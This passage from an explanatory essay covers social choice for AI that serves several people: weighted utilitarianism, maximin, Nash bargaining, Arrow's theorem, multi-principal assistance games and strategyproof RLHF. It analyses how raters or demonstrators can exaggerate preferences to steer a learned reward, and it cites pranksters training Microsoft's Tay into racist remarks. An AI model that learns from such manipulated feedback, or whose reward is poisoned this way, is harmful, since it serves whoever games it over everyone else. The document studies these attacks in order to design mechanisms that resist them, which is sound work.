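For Anna and Ben, this rules out ranking Y below both X and Z. A lottery with a 55% chance of X and a 45% chance of Z is worth 0.55 to Anna and 0.45k to Ben, less than each would get from Y, so Y must be better overall than the lottery. But the theorem allows any positive weights, and changing Ben's weight has the same effect as changing k. With suitable weights, any of the three jobs can rank first. Greaves accepts the criticism that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

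In another argument, Harsanyi argued for equal weights by considering what an impartial observer would prefer with an equal chance of being each member of society. Here, the observer would have to weigh being Anna with X against being Ben with Z, which requires the missing comparison.

Sen and the economist John Weymark made a different objection, that even within one person, a utility inferred from gambles may not measure well-being. Anna might accept Y in place of a 60% chance of X because she dislikes risk, although Y does her only half as much good as X. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so there was no separate quantity for Harsanyi to mismeasure. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Her dismissal seems too quick when a robot serves someone who knows they are anxious about gambles.

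Critics have also questioned the second condition. If X and Z are equally good overall, the condition implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than doing X, even though the coin gives Ben a chance. The theorem also requires preferences over lotteries. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites it to justify training language models on the sum of users' utilities, but acknowledges in a footnote that its own utilities are for outcomes that are certain, not lotteries.

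### The worst-off person and the fair bargain

Another rule is to maximise the utility of whoever gets least. If each person's worst job is set to 0, X gives Ben nothing and Z gives Anna nothing, so Y is the best choice for every k. The result depends on where the zero points are set, however. Harsanyi explains that adding utilities requires comparing differences in utility between people, while protecting the worst-off person requires comparing their levels of utility. Suppose k is 1 and Ben is better off than Anna, so that all his utilities should be 2 higher. He then gets at least 2 from every job, Anna is always the worst off, and the robot should do X. If Anna is better off by 2 instead, the robot should do Z, but IRL can't tell these situations apart.

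The Nash bargaining solution chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of people's gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If failing to agree would leave each person with their worst job, which has utility 0, the products are 0 for X, 0.3k for Y and 0 for Z. Ben's scale multiplies every product equally, so Y wins whatever k is, which is an advantage when the scale is unknown.

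But someone has to specify what happens without an agreement, and behaviour in other situations may not reveal it. If the robot does Z by default, any change would make Ben worse off, so the robot keeps doing Z. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy's Nash welfare as the product of its values to each person. With rewards from IRL, the choice then depends on the arbitrary constants. Adding 1 to all of Anna's utilities changes the products to 0, 0.8k and k, so Z is chosen.

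*Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats both the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as ways of setting everyone's scale after looking at all their utilities together. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. With both disagreement utilities at 0, it would have the robot do Y with probability 10/11 and Z with probability 1/11, so that each person gets about 55% of their maximum.

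### Using only rankings

Rankings need no common scale, but Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all four conditions listed by Sen (2008) in *Social choice*. The rule must work for any set of rankings and respect unanimous preferences. Its ranking of two options must not depend on how people rank a third, and it must not simply follow one person.

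The Borda count violates the condition about third options, as in the college chatbot example, where removing an unpopular answer changed the winner. Its more basic weakness is that it ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. Anna and Ben rank the three jobs in opposite orders, so with two points for first place and one for second, each job gets two points. They would tie whether Y was almost as good as the best job for both of them or almost worthless.

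Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider comparable utilities the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. But comparing utilities again requires the missing scale factor k. Alamdari and colleagues offer a useful compromise. They have each person rank every possible policy, including random ones, and score a policy by the share of all policies that the person likes less. Rescaling or shifting a person's reward doesn't change that share.

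With one decision and three jobs, a policy is a set of three probabilities, and the possible policies form a triangle. Anna prefers Y to 60% of the triangle's area, and Ben prefers it to 50%. These shares add up to a Borda score of 1.1 for Y, while X and Z score 1 each, and no mixture scores higher than Y. The tie disappears because rankings of gambles show how strongly each person feels, relative to their own best and worst outcomes.

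A more egalitarian version maximises the lowest of these shares. Alamdari and colleagues proved that, however many people there are, there is always a policy that each person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. They tested their rules on a simulated inspector who could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. In one test, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and a random factor scaled each person's penalties. The table shows two measures of how evenly the rules treated them, after rescaling each person's results to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is 0 when everyone is treated equally. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the results, and higher is better.

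| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Highest minimum | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda, by share of policies | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Highest minimum share of policies | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The sum gave almost no weight to one person, which is a fair warning to anyone who adds raw IRL rewards, but the test's design favoured the new rules. If the random factors had represented real differences in what people stood to lose, the sum should have reflected them. The comparison also left out a sum of utilities with equal ranges, which would have cancelled the factors too.

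The share of policies to which a person prefers Y depends on how someone lists the options. If the list included two equivalent versions of Z, Anna would prefer Y to 84% of policies and Ben would prefer it to only 25%. The rule that protects the lowest share would then move the robot towards Z, although nothing has changed for either of them.

### Assistance games with several people

So far, Anna and Ben have behaved as if nobody were watching, but they may behave differently once they know that the robot will act on what it infers.

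An assistance game models a person and a robot that both receive the person's reward, although only the person knows at first what that reward is. The robot learns about it from the person's actions. With one person, there is no conflict of interest and so no reason to mislead the robot. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied what happens when the robot acts for several people. In their version of learning from demonstrations:

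1. Each person has a private reward function and demonstrates some behaviour.
2. The robot uses IRL to estimate each person's reward.
3. A social welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, combines the estimates.
4. The robot follows the best policy for the combined reward.

Each person cares about what they get while demonstrating and about what the robot does later:

total utility = α × value of own demonstration + (1 − α) × value of the robot's policy

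If α is small, people lose little by demonstrating something they don't like. Suppose a heating system sets the temperature to the average of what two people show it. Anna likes 18 degrees and Ben likes 22. If both are honest, the room will be at 20, but Ben can get it to 22 by sitting through one demonstration at 26.

Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program to find such exaggerations when maximum entropy IRL learns from pooled demonstrations. On a small grid, the program calculated the best demonstration for one of two people. When the other person had similar preferences, the first person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the other person cared only about a feature that the first didn't value, the first did better by exaggerating.

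### When a demonstration is a vote

If the environment has no states, a demonstration is just a choice of action, and the robot's rule for combining demonstrations is a voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies when α is small enough. With at least three possible outcomes and no restriction on preferences, any non-random rule that always makes honesty the best strategy also makes one person a dictator. A random rule can avoid a permanent dictator, for instance by drawing a name and doing that person's favourite job, but that rule would never choose Y for Anna and Ben because Y is neither person's favourite.

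Suppose a third housemate, Carol, likes Y best, and the robot does the job with the most votes, breaking ties at random. If all three are honest, each job has one vote and Anna can expect (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.53. If she votes for Y instead, it wins and she gets 0.6, so she gains about 0.07 by hiding her preference for X.

Now suppose each person votes by controlling the robot while it does the job once. If Anna demonstrates Y, she loses 0.4 during the demonstration and gains 0.07 each time the robot later repeats the group's choice. Demonstrating Y is worthwhile only if the robot will repeat that choice more than six times.

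Fickinger and colleagues analysed this drawback using a bandit problem, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. The people know their own payoffs and take turns controlling the robot, which observes only the actions they pick. To make utilities comparable, the researchers assumed that each person's utilities add up to 1, much as in Sen's alternative rule.

They proved that if a person has T turns and the robot then acts once, any strategy that picks the person's favourite less than a fraction g of the time is worse than an honest one, provided that

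T > R / ((1 − g)D)

where R is the person's highest reward and D is the smallest gap between it and a lower one. The left side of the rearranged condition, T(1 − g)D > R, is the least that the false choices cost, and R is the most that the robot's action could repay. For Anna, whose highest reward is 1 and smallest gap is 0.4, more than 25 turns are enough to make any strategy with under 90% honest choices a mistake.

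The result relies on the robot acting only once. If it repeated its choice 1,000 times, the same argument would require more than 25,000 turns. People usually want a robot to do far more work than they demonstrate, so this is a serious limitation.

### Sharing control of the robot

The proposed remedy lets everyone operate the robot for several turns, counts each person's most frequent action as their vote, and has the robot do whatever gets the most votes. To change her vote, Anna would have to act against her own preference about half the time. If the robot then acts only once, this isn't worthwhile for her when she operates it for more than five turns. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when casting a false vote does not itself make the voter worse off.

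Even honest votes don't reveal the best compromise. If Anna always picks X and Ben always picks Z, the robot never learns that both find Y acceptable. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot learning from several perfectly rational people can therefore keep losing welfare at a constant rate. With only one such person, it just needs to copy that person's favourite action. Less reliable people would reveal more because they would sometimes pick their second choice.

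A second mechanism reveals everyone's full ranking. The robot carries out a person's chosen action only if that person has not picked it before, so Anna gets X once, then Y, then Z. People have reason to choose their favourites first because they discount later rewards and the process may end at any time. An action gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. The robot eventually picks an action, half the time purely at random and otherwise with probability proportional to the action's points.

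For Anna and Ben, X and Z earn 4/3 points each and Y earns 1. The robot therefore does Y about 30% of the time and X and Z about 35% each, even though Y is best if Anna's and Ben's utilities have equal ranges. The mechanism guarantees that, even in the worst case, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare the robot achieves on average is at most a constant times √(M log M), where M is the number of actions. For 100 actions, √(M log M) is about 21.

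Five months later, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) called a situation "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. If the weight of those actions relative to the robot's is greater than the highest reward divided by the smallest gap between rewards, nobody gains by lying, whatever the mechanism. For Anna, this threshold is 2.5.

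Smaller stakes also help. In the vote with three people and three options, a third of all possible utilities give a person some reason to lie when the demonstration itself has no value. When it matters as much as the robot's action, the share falls to a ninth. (The earlier paper put the reduction at one ninth, but it is two ninths.)

Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist remarks within a day. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where racist messages have consequences for the sender. The example supports learning from behaviour that people have their own reasons to get right, such as driving to work.

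### Feedback that costs nothing

People who compare chatbot answers lose nothing by giving a false preference. In the earlier example, 60% of students wanted essay tips only (A), but tips with information about grants (B) won the Borda count. If those students falsely ranked grants only (C) above B, B's Borda count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that learns a separate reward for each rater and maximises the average. In the paper's worst case, a single rater who disagrees with the others makes the result almost worthless by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Exaggeration is easy because the model effectively sets β to 1 for everybody, so a rater who answers more consistently appears to care more.

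They also used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that any method that always makes honesty the best strategy achieves, in the worst case, no more than 1/n of the best possible welfare for n raters. Their alternative makes honesty only approximately the best strategy. It estimates each person's feature weights, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by judging policies cautiously. If Carol likes 20 degrees, Ben likes 22 and the third person likes 18, the median is 20, and it stays at 20 when Ben claims to want 26.

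Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but their proof makes the strong assumption that the policy can set the total of each feature independently. A car can't do that with time in each lane, since more time in one means less in another. The median also ignores how strongly people care, which is how it limits exaggeration. For example, when information about grants mattered far more to the poorer 40% of students, the average favoured including it, but the median would not. The method can approach the highest average welfare only if the median and the average favour the same policy.

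Keeping people's rewards separate has one clear benefit over pooling. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes findings, including one by Hollender and Kraiczy, that when the reward must be a weighted sum of features, a model fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank b above a even though every person prefers a. A sum of accurately inferred individual utilities with positive weights always ranks a above b in that case.

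Designers can also limit how badly any one person fares. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare subject to bounds on harm to individuals or groups, and illustrates them with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The total still depends on a common scale, but a bound can be set on each person's own scale. If the robot must give each person at least half of the gain from their worst job to their favourite, only Y qualifies, whatever k is. If the bound is 60%, none of the three jobs qualifies.
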